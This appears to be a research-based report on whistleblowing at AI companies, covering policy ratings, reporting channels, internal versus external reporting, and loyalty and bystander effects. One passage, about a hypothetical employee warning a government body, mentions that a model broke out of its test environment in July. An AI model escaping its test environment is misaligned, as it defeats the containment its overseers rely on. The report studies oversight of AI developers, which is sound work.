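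An AI company could use the same method to ask whether staff have seen anyone misreport a safety test. Suppose it surveys 200 people and 2 of them have. If the system changes answers independently, it will record about 42 complaints, give or take 6, and that random variation will hide the two real reports. But if the company fixes the number of automatic complaints at 40, any total above 40 means that somebody really said "yes", and a manager trying to identify that person would have more than 40 candidates. The company would still not know what the person saw, but it could open an inquiry into its testing without anyone having to come forward first, which most hotlines don't allow. Staff would have to trust whoever ran the survey, so an outside organization would be a better choice than the company's personnel department.

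### Published policies at AI companies

Employees of AI companies have to know about a reporting channel before they can trust it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that asks the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. One wrote, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and added that asking about them felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken a course on internal whistleblowing.

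AIWI collected these statements for a campaign and doesn't say how many people it interviewed or what the satisfied ones told it, so the statements can't show how common distrust is. They do show that an employee can read a public policy at home without anyone noticing, which is a practical benefit of publishing it.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive confidentiality agreements. Anthropic was about to publish its own when Transformer covered the subject in late 2025. They were the only two companies with a public whistleblowing policy among the nine in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June. Google and Meta describe their channels in public codes of conduct but keep the details internal. AIWI's table still lists OpenAI's policy as the only public one, probably because AIWI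 compiled the table before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic also has a broader internal policy on breaches of law and company rules, so the ratings in the index and AIWI's table may partly concern different documents.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also scored the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
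|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety concerns | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored between 0 and 0.5. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score can mean that a company has a poor policy or that it is secretive. Google had no public policy but scored almost as well as Anthropic because it answered FLI's questionnaire. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much.

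Ratings also depend on which document the raters read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. On "speak-up culture" it gave xAI 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent, the reverse of FLI's ranking. xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, while OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is in a separate policy that the study did not count. An employee can learn little from either score about where it is safer to speak up. As Brown's study found, a strong written policy doesn't mean that managers think the process works.

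In FLI's table, no company earned a point for measuring how many reports it receives, how long investigations take, how often reporters suffer retaliation or how satisfied they are. AIWI likewise found that none of the six companies it rated publishes such results. The practice is not unusual elsewhere: AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Meta was the only company to earn points from FLI for training its staff to use the reporting system, which fits the lack of knowledge that insiders described to AIWI.

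### Who receives the reports

OpenAI told FLI that staff can report to a board member, the compliance officer, the legal department, the personnel department or an outside service. Transformer objected that the channels ran through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the whistleblower sued. Such a lawyer has reason to see a report as a threat to the company, even if she investigates it honestly. On whether reports go to an impartial recipient, FLI gave OpenAI 3 out of 10, Anthropic 5 and Google 8.

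Anthropic's safety framework, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, lets staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to train or release models. An engineer who thinks a training run breaks the company's rules might be reporting to the person who approved it. Anthropic also promises a way to report the officer's own conduct to board members, but the engineer would have to decide that his complaint is about the officer and not the run. Meta is preparing a procedure under which all reports of breaches of its safety framework would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer. A powerful executive would then see the reports, but that won't reassure someone who objects to that executive's plans.

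The range of concerns a policy covers also matters. OpenAI selected breaches of law, breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns and pressure to suppress them when FLI asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers. It did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or outside evaluators. The evaluator with the falsified score could probably still report a breach of law or of the safety framework, but she would have to make that argument herself, which makes reporting harder for someone who already doubts her proof. Anthropic's policy does cover such statements. Since February 2026, its staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the company's safety framework, so an employee who isn't sure what she saw can ask about it without accusing anyone.

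According to FLI's summary, California's SB 53 now requires developers to give covered employees at least an anonymous internal channel for good-faith concerns about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The developer must also send anyone who raises a concern monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. These updates should keep employees from mistaking a slow investigation for none. To send them, the company needs a way to write to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a coded mailbox on an outside server. FLI gave Anthropic full marks for anonymous two-way communication and OpenAI none, although OpenAI had said its staff could report anonymously with technical protection. OpenAI's score may simply reflect a published policy that doesn't explain how investigators reply.

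An engineer who objects to a training run may not be a covered employee, and would then have no legal right to use the company's reporting channel. The company could easily open that channel to everyone, and would have little reason to keep two systems. Employees unsure of their legal category would then no longer have to ask a company lawyer whether they may use it.

In late 2025 the European Union also launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI companies to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its main advantage over any internal channel is that the people who receive the reports don't work for the accused company. The tool may also push companies to improve their internal channels, because employees whose reports are ignored can now go to the AI Office.

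### Does open debate replace formal reports?

People at AI companies could reply that hotlines matter less there than at a bank or a clothing factory. Researchers are used to criticizing one another's work, and some joined because they were worried about AI. If an engineer can object to a training run in a meeting and his managers postpone it, he doesn't need a compliance officer. A company like that might receive almost no formal reports because managers act on concerns raised informally.

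Open debate works fairly well for the reckless training run, because colleagues can examine the same evidence and disagree with a plan without accusing anyone of misconduct. It is much less useful for the falsified test. The person who changed the score won't disclose it, and an evaluator who raises it in a meeting is publicly accusing a colleague of lying. Even a company where people openly debate the future of AI may have no safe way for her to report it.

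Debate can also make people think someone has dealt with their concern. Suppose the engineer raises his objection, three senior people thank him and the run goes ahead on schedule. He may feel that he has done his duty, but nobody has opened a case, set a deadline or recorded why the company rejected his argument. A board member who later asks how many safety concerns staff have reported will be told there were none. A formal report is slower and less pleasant, but it requires someone to respond.

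The evidence on how open the companies are is poor. The Movchan Agency's survey of AI workers who keep quiet in meetings is weak evidence that debate is less free than its reputation suggests. But the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October feared for its culture of open disagreement, so even these critics believed it had had one. FLI suggests testing openness directly with an anonymous survey, in which at least 70 percent of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company confident in its culture could run this survey with hard garbling and publish how many of the objections staff raised in the past year changed a decision.

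## What moves a report outside the organization

Few reports leave the organization. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) cites a study of Australian public servants in which 97 percent of whistleblowing began inside the organization and 90 percent stayed there.

### A thousand callers in Britain

Public Concern at Work, a British charity, gives free advice by phone to people worried about wrongdoing at their workplace. Its advisers take notes in case the person calls again. *Whistleblowing* (2013), by the charity and the University of Greenwich, uses the notes on 1,000 callers from 2009 and 2010 to trace whom each caller had told, in what order, and what followed. 868 of the callers had already reported the problem at least once.

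| Who received the report | First report (868 people) | Second (483) | Third (141) | Fourth (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Higher manager | 22% | 33% | 16% | 9% |
| The wrongdoer | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| Formal grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% | 27% |
| Union | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 21% | 18% |
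| Other independent body, such as the police | 3% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Media | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 9% |

Excluding recipients who fit no category, 7 percent of first reports went outside the organization, compared with 23 percent of second reports and 36 percent of third reports. The share probably rises because those who carry on have fewer managers left to try, not necessarily because people grow bolder with each attempt. Most callers had stopped before a third report, and in a vignette study of Israeli nurses, willingness to report fell at every step.

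Vandekerckhove and Phillips, who reanalyzed the same calls, conclude that people generally make two or three internal attempts before they go outside, but their list of common reporting sequences suggests that one attempt is more typical. For 158 callers, the last known report went to a regulator or another independent body. Of these, 29 had told nobody else, at least 66 had told one manager once, and at most 60 had made two or more internal reports first.

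Callers also told the advisers what each report had achieved.

| Result, by the caller's account | After the first report (637 people) | After the second (309) | After the third (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 63% | 44% |
| An investigation the caller doubted | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| An investigation the caller trusted | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| The wrongdoing stopped | 6% | 6% | 4% |

Retaliation also became more common with each report. Employers had dismissed at least 8 percent of callers after a first report, 11 percent after a second and 13 percent after a third. They had imposed lesser formal penalties, such as suspension or demotion, on at least 11, 14 and 19 percent, respectively.

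Better results seem to come from reporting to a different recipient rather than from persistence itself. In the next table, a result is positive if the caller trusted the investigation or the wrongdoing had stopped.

| Recipient | Positive after a first report | Positive after a second report |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher manager | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
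| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other independent body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |
| All recipients | 16% of 639 | 25% of 288 |

The shift away from line managers and toward regulators and other specialists accounts for the whole increase in the overall rate. If each kind of recipient had done as well with second reports as with first ones, this shift alone would have raised the rate to 27 percent, slightly above the actual figure.

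This is only modest evidence that outsiders get more done. Callers may have taken their strongest cases to regulators, and a positive result usually meant that an investigation looked promising. The wrongdoing had stopped in 2 of the 69 reports to regulators with a known result. The sample also makes managers look worse than they are, because employees whose managers fixed the problem had little reason to call an advice line.

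### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using mostly interviews and press reports. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a "no" for the lower end and as a "yes" for the upper end.

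| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside | 50% |
| Last report went outside | At least 83% |
| First report came within a year of the discovery | At least 67% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
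| Moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Deterrent: loss of social standing | 47–77% |
| Deterrent: fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterrent: doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

The typical whistleblower in this group was a well-educated man in his forties with a middle or senior position in a very large organization. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing, and the wrongdoing was still going on in four out of five cases. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified.

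A list of famous cases overstates how often people go outside the organization, because reports that stay inside rarely become famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 900 of them never go outside, the same share as in the Australian study. If one in 10 of those who go outside becomes famous, but only one in 450 of the rest, the list will contain 10 people who went outside and 2 who didn't. People who went outside then make up 83 percent of the list, although they are only 10 percent of everyone who reported.

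Fame distorts the other figures too. Beri and Baker suspect the 13 percent for anonymity is too low because a named whistleblower makes a better news story. A dismissal or a death threat also makes a better story than a quiet return to work, so the retaliation figures are probably too high. The lists include only people whose reports succeeded, and the data on deterrents come from people who reported anyway.

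Beri and Baker defend their data by noting that the British callers also moved toward outside recipients over time. That supports the direction of the shift but not its size, because half of the famous whistleblowers made their first report outside the organization, compared with 7 percent of the callers.

### Reasons to go outside

The best-supported reason employees report wrongdoing outside the organization is that an internal report was ignored. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers in the 1990s, many of whom had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told their line manager and then a senior manager, expecting each to fix the problem, and thought of going to outside authorities only after both had failed to.

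Rothschild and Miethe found that managers' efforts to discredit or punish an employee were the main reason a worried employee became a "persistent resister", who now wanted to clear their own name as well as stop the wrongdoing. In a British survey of health service staff, those who had followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were more likely to go outside the organization if the procedure failed or led to retaliation. An official procedure may therefore keep reports inside only if it works.

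The wrongdoer's rank should affect whether a report goes outside, because it determines who inside the organization is independent of the wrongdoer. Vandekerckhove and Phillips interpret the order in which callers approached recipients as a search for increasingly independent ones. A line manager is usually independent of a dishonest clerk, and a compliance officer may be independent of a dishonest line manager, but few people in a company are independent of its chief executive. Among the callers, 72 percent said the wrongdoer outranked them and 42 percent thought the whole organization was corrupt. Neither analysis of the calls tests whether these callers were the ones who went outside, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

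Serious harm to the public predicts external reporting less well than one might expect. Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich found that 74 percent of the cases involved harm to people outside the workforce, such as patients or customers. Nine in ten first reports were internal, so most of these callers must still have started with a manager. The researchers did not record how severe the harm was, so possibly only the gravest dangers send people straight to a regulator.

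People also need to know of someone outside who will take a report. Unskilled workers took 18 percent of their second reports to independent bodies other than regulators, compared with 11 percent for all callers, but hardly ever used compliance offices or hotlines. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that these workers see a hotline as part of management. In Norway, employees in contact with a union were more likely to take a concern beyond their line manager. A British nurse knows that a regulator inspects her hospital, but an AI engineer may never have heard that the EU's AI Office accepts reports, and may doubt that any American agency could assess his report.

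### Retaliation before and after an outside report

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found in a meta-analysis that people who report externally suffer more retaliation, though for many of them it began before they went outside. The political scientist Rodney Smith thinks employers may punish employees for bypassing the proper channels if their first report is external. He thinks retaliation against those who reported internally first may be a continuation of retaliation that began before they went outside.

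Retaliation against internal reports can by itself produce a large difference in retaliation rates between employees who also report externally and those who don't. Suppose 100 people report internally and 30 suffer retaliation. Half of those 30 then go to a regulator, but only 7 of the other 70 do. A survey would show that 15 of the 22 external reporters (68 percent) had suffered retaliation, compared with 15 of the 78 who reported only internally (19 percent). External reporting would appear to greatly increase the risk of retaliation, even though all the retaliation happened before anyone went to the regulator.

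The British calls fit this explanation better because they show the order of events. At least 71 callers had lost their jobs after their first report, when almost everyone was still reporting internally. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no consistent sign that employers treated people worse after a report to an outside body than after an internal one. The only significant difference was at the third report, when people who went to an independent body other than a regulator fared better. But only 58 callers described how management had responded at that stage, and some may have stopped calling before their employer learned of the outside report. The calls make it doubtful that going outside is the main cause of retaliation, but it could still make things worse.

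### Should employees report inside first?

Many employers want staff to report internally first, for good reasons. A manager can stop a dangerous test the same afternoon, while a regulator must first find out what the test is. A colleague can clear up an employee's misunderstanding before anyone's reputation suffers. Internal reports also protect confidential information. Some British callers who worked with patients or children feared that an outside report would breach their professional duty of confidentiality. An AI researcher could reveal how to build a dangerous model while trying to warn about it.

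An earlier internal report may also make a regulator more likely to act. Callers said that regulators did nothing about 8 of the 19 concerns (42%) that were reported to them first, 10 of the 32 (31%) that had been reported once before, and 5 of the 18 (28%) that had been reported twice before. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference.

The main objection to reporting internally is that it can warn the wrongdoer. Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus studied 33 legal cases of employees fired for whistleblowing and found that internal reports usually failed, partly because most of the employees had gone to managers who were involved in the wrongdoing. External reports more often led to investigations and changes. The sample contains few internal reports that went well, because everyone in it had been fired and gone to court. Miceli and Near found that internal and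 external reports did not differ significantly in effectiveness in three broader surveys of US federal employees and North American auditors.

Internal reporting also reveals the reporter's identity. Vandekerckhove and Phillips note that most people who used a compliance office or hotline had already told a manager, so managers would know who had made a supposedly confidential complaint. They would also know who had sent an anonymous letter to a regulator a month later. Someone who wants to stay anonymous has to decide that before raising the concern with a manager.

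Whether to report inside or outside first therefore depends on the case. The engineer who objects to a reckless training run has good reason to start inside, because his managers already know the plan and an outside report might have to describe how the company trains its models. The evaluator with the falsified score needs a recipient who is independent of whoever changed it, since that person could delete the original results. A board member might be independent enough, but she might have to go to a regulator. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the main federal proposals on AI whistleblowers would protect both internal and external reports, so they would leave her that choice.

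### What the 2024 letter asked for

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 others asked AI companies for an anonymous process through which staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Once an adequate process exists, they accept that employees should use it before going public. Until then, they think employees should remain free to tell the public.

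This differs from an ordinary internal-first rule because the first recipient could already be outside the company. The anonymous internal channel that California now requires would not by itself meet the signers' condition. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that people should be able to get concerns addressed without having to trust the company alone to handle them.

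Saunders also distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and some details of safety measures. This distinction weakens the argument from confidentiality in many cases. The evaluator can disclose that two scores differ without helping anyone build a model, but the engineer may find it harder to explain his fears without revealing a trade secret.

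The list of signers suggests that current employees felt more exposed than former ones. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, and he worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

### General warnings and hidden facts

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signers by September.

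The letter's signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An Anthropic engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed. The letter makes a policy request and accuses no company of wrongdoing, so the number of signers is very weak evidence of how many would report a falsified test.

Individual employees have made much starker statements. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. It matters that a senior employee gave this warning in his own name, but it did not expose anything his employer was hiding. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from loss of control over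 AI at 10 percent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

An outside body that wants to check whether a company keeps to its rules needs a much narrower claim. The evaluator could tell it which model she tested, on what date, what the original score was and what the company published. The outside body could then ask for the test logs and compare them with the published result. A general letter doesn't identify which logs to request, even if 1,300 named employees sign it, so one anonymous employee with a precise claim can be more useful for verification.

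People who sign letters may also have specific facts to report. The 2024 signers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. A general warning is safer because it needn't contain anything confidential, so we would expect more warnings than specific reports even if many employees knew of specific problems. Letters may also lead to reports indirectly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed in July partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. An employee who knows that colleagues share a worry may find it easier to raise a particular case.

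Employees can give specific warnings before harm occurs. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could break out of its test environment, as one did in July, and told a government body. The employee could have named the model and described the weak point, which an expert could have examined beforehand. It is unclear whether current law would have protected the report.

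### Outside evaluators as recipients

Independent evaluators such as METR could serve as the expert organization in the 2024 letter. They understand the tests, may already have access to the model and can often judge a technical claim faster than a regulator. They can't force a company to hand over documents, but evidence from the British calls suggests that a recipient can be useful without a regulator's powers. In those calls, independent bodies other than regulators produced a positive result in 9 of 14 first reports and 17 of 32 second ones.

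Evaluators need a company's permission to test its unreleased models, so they may hesitate to pursue a complaint that could end their access. The police and professional bodies usually don't depend on the company in this way. Contact with evaluators can also be risky for employees, as one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says he learned. A company could reduce both problems if its contract with an evaluator allowed any employee to contact the evaluator in confidence, and allowed the evaluator to take what it hears to the board or a regulator. The right would have to cover all staff, because if only three people ever speak to the evaluator, the company can easily guess who reported a problem.

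## Loyalty to colleagues and the number of people who know

An evaluator who learns that a colleague falsified a test score worries about proof, retaliation and whether a report would change anything, even if she barely knows him. If he has sat next to her for three years and helped her get the job, reporting him would also feel like a betrayal. And if six other people have seen the real and falsified scores, she may wonder why she has to be the one to speak.

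### Friends and superiors

*Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. The experimenters described or staged wrongdoing, randomly varied how close the participant was to the wrongdoer, and asked how likely the participant would be to report it. Most of the experiments compared a wrongdoer who was a friend, a likeable colleague or a member of the participant's own group with one who was more distant. The others compared a peer with a superior.

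| Comparison | Number of effects | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or group member rather than someone distant | 16 | −0.46 | −0.64 to −0.27 |
| Peer rather than superior | 7 | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| All comparisons together | 23 | −0.21 | −0.42 to 0.00 |

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve and half of participants are willing to report a distant colleague, a d of −0.46 means about a third are willing to report a friend. If half are willing to report a superior, a d of 0.34 means about 63 percent are willing to report a peer.

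The two effects nearly cancel for a friend of equal rank. If they simply add up, participants are only 0.12 standard deviations less willing to report him than to report a superior they hardly know. The combined figure of −0.21 is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many experiments of each type researchers happened to run. Mixing the two types may also explain why Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found in 2005 that people were more willing to report wrongdoers who were close to them.

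These results concern only what participants said they would do, because experimenters can't randomly assign people real friends who commit fraud. Real friendship could matter more than the experiments suggest, because a participant who says she would report an imaginary friend doesn't risk losing a real one. But vignette studies tend to exaggerate effects, so friendship could also matter less.

The effect of friendship also varied widely between experiments. It was −1.34 among Philippine military cadets but only about −0.2 among American nurses who read about a colleague's incompetence. Two experiments resemble the AI cases. When American online workers imagined a colleague exaggerating how well a device detects cancer in children, closeness hardly mattered (−0.12). It mattered much more among Chinese software engineers whose team leader wanted to hide a failing project from senior management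 (−0.61). People may find it easier to set friendship aside when children's lives are at stake, but this is a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

The effect of rank was more consistent. All seven experiments found that people were more willing to report a peer than a superior, including one in which graduate students read about falsified research data (0.39). None tested cases where the wrongdoer was junior to the observer. Many people do report their superiors, including most callers to the British advice line, but we can't tell from the calls how many others kept quiet.

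### Fairness against loyalty

Someone who protects a colleague may be acting on principle. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that whistleblowing brings two moral values into conflict. Fairness requires people to apply the same rules to everyone, while loyalty requires them to favor their own group.

In the first of five studies, 83 people recruited online said how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to murder. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average answer was 5.32 when the offender was a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a family member. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28.

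Waytz and colleagues then tried to shift these values by having some participants write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, and others argue the reverse. Those who had defended justice were more willing to report (d = 0.47 among 142 people, and 0.36 in a repeat with 151). The essays affected willingness to report friends and relatives but made almost no difference for strangers, as one would expect if loyalty holds people back.

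Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had or hadn't reported someone they knew. Those who had reported rated fairness as the stronger influence (8.0 out of 10, against 4.7 for loyalty), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.6 against 4.5). But these were the only two values they could rate, and loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear. When coders read the accounts of those who had kept quiet, they found loyalty in only 36 of 74.

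Only the last study measured behavior. In it, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw a sloppy typing task supposedly done by the previous participant. The researchers asked them whether that person had broken any rules and should be blocked from future studies. The fairness group was harsher (d = 0.37). But the participants risked nothing, didn't know the other worker and spoke up only because someone asked. Waytz and colleagues acknowledged in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets.

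*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) looked for the same trade-off among federal employees. The researchers used the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey to compare 1,764 observers of wrongdoing who had told someone with authority with 1,312 who had told nobody. They used 14 measures of values, working conditions and fears to predict who had reported.

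Concern for people outside the organization had the largest effect. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise a person's chance of reporting from 57 percent, the average in this group, to 64 percent. Each extra point on the four-point loyalty scale multiplied the odds by 0.88, which would lower that chance from 57 to 54 percent. When Dungan and colleagues also adjusted for how often the wrongdoing happened and what it cost, the effect of loyalty was no longer statistically significant. Neither concern for outsiders nor loyalty predicted whether people who reported had gone outside the organization.

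The scales partly measure things other than values. The loyalty questions asked whether people would worry about getting someone in trouble or harming their relationship with co-workers. An employee who feels no loyalty but dreads being shunned would score high, so the scale partly measures fear of retaliation. The questions on concern for others included a statement that the respondent would "go to bat for the rights of others" despite ridicule. Someone who has already reported wrongdoing will naturally agree with that.

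Dungan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking 150 employed people about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Loyalty and concern for others were the only significant predictors of willingness to report, and loyalty was the stronger predictor. But participants ranked loyalty only eleventh of the 14 factors when asked what would influence someone at their workplace. This suggests that employees may underestimate how much loyalty affects them, although the study again measured only intentions.

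Loyalty can also be a reason to speak, as when an employee reports a colleague because he is damaging a company she loves. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalty to a narrow group, such as their team, and loyalty to a wider one that includes it. In a laboratory experiment for the dissertation *Understanding the cognitive and affective underpinnings of whistleblowing*, students who identified strongly with their university were more likely to report a wrongdoer from their own group without being asked.

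### What close teams do

Team cohesion can discourage some reports of wrongdoing and encourage others. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used the same federal survey to study 2,901 people who had observed wrongdoing, about half of them by someone in their own workgroup. It measured cohesion by how strongly people agreed that their work unit had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork.

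| Where the wrongdoer worked | Reporting rate in the least cohesive teams | Reporting rate in the most cohesive teams |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the observer's workgroup | 61% | 48% |
| Outside it | 42% | 59% |

Bergemann and Aven think members of close teams protect one another but also expect their teammates to support them if they report an outsider. In teams that get on badly, members feel little loyalty to one another, and some may report a teammate because of a grudge.

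The survey measured cohesion after the event, so a report could have damaged the team's cohesion, rather than cohesion affecting whether people reported. Bergemann and Aven therefore repeated the analysis without people whose report had brought any reaction from managers or co-workers, and again with only the reporters who had stayed anonymous. The pattern remained in both. It also appeared in a vignette experiment with 294 employed people that randomly varied the team's cohesion and whether the wrongdoer belonged to it. The experiment can test for a causal effect, while the survey shows only a correlation, but the experiment again measures intentions, whereas the survey covers actual reports.

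A close team that reports less wrongdoing may still stop some of it, because teammates can confront the wrongdoer themselves. The survey would count that as not reporting. A private conversation may be enough to stop a colleague from padding his expenses, but if someone has falsified a safety test, it could leave the published score uncorrected.

### When other people know

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students hold a discussion over an intercom, and one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were. Psychologists use the term "bystander effect" for this tendency of each person to be less likely to act when others also know, partly because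 each feels less responsible.

More listeners also mean more people who might help. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent, so the victim is almost as likely to get help as with a single listener.

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect with problems at work. People were less willing to raise a problem with management if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). The effect held after they adjusted for how safe people felt and whether they expected a result, so fear and futility don't fully explain it. The researchers expected it to be strongest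 where colleagues have good relationships with managers, because people can then easily assume that one of those colleagues will speak up.

The problems in these studies weren't necessarily wrongdoing. In *Reporting Fraud*, Brink, Eller and Gan (2015) studied fraud and found a bystander effect when the evidence was strong but not when it was weak. The effect arose because people felt less personally responsible when others also knew. When the evidence was weak, people may have been so reluctant to report that other witnesses made little difference.

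Evidence from people who saw real wrongdoing is mixed. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) describes a survey of a military base in which observers were less likely to report if their co-workers were afraid to or thought someone else would. But *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing* (Miceli and Near, 1988) found that observers in 22 organizations were more likely to report if they belonged to larger work groups. A large work group may include few witnesses, but this finding still doesn't support the idea that people in bigger groups leave reporting to others.

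Workplace studies therefore support the direction of the laboratory effect but not its size. A bystander in an emergency has a minute or two to act, while wrongdoing at work can last for months, long enough for a witness to notice that nobody else has reported it. Other witnesses can also confirm a report, and they make an anonymous reporter harder to identify. In the earlier decision rule, other witnesses lower D, the felt duty to report, but they can also lower q, the chance of retaliation.

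### The chance that at least one person reports

It is tempting to think that a company can't keep a secret that hundreds of people know. Suppose N people know about some wrongdoing and each independently has a probability r of reporting it outside. The chance that nobody does is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)^N

If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting wrongdoing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent with 50 people and 98 percent with 200. The 2 percent is illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate at AI companies and external reports are rare everywhere.

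The result depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose instead that in half of all organizations nobody would ever report outside, because everyone shares the same loyalty, fear or confidence in the leadership, and that in the other half each person has a 4 percent chance of doing so. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a report is now only 44 percent with 50 people and 50 percent with 200. Adding more people can't raise it above 50 percent, because half of the organizations would produce no report at any size.

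The bystander effect could also cancel the advantage of having more people who know. The last column of the table shows the result if each person's chance of reporting falls in inverse proportion to the number who know, from 10 percent with 10 people to 0.5 percent with 200.

| People who know | Each has a 2% chance | Half of organizations at 0%, half at 4% | Each person's chance falls as more people know |
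|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 64% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 63% |

All of these inputs are invented, but the comparison shows that shared silence can matter more than the number of people who know. Shared silence also affects what an outsider can conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is breaking its safety rules, and that 200 employees would know if it were. If each employee independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting, a long silence should lower the regulator's estimate to under 2 percent. If no employee would report in half of all organizations, the same silence should lower it only to 33 percent.

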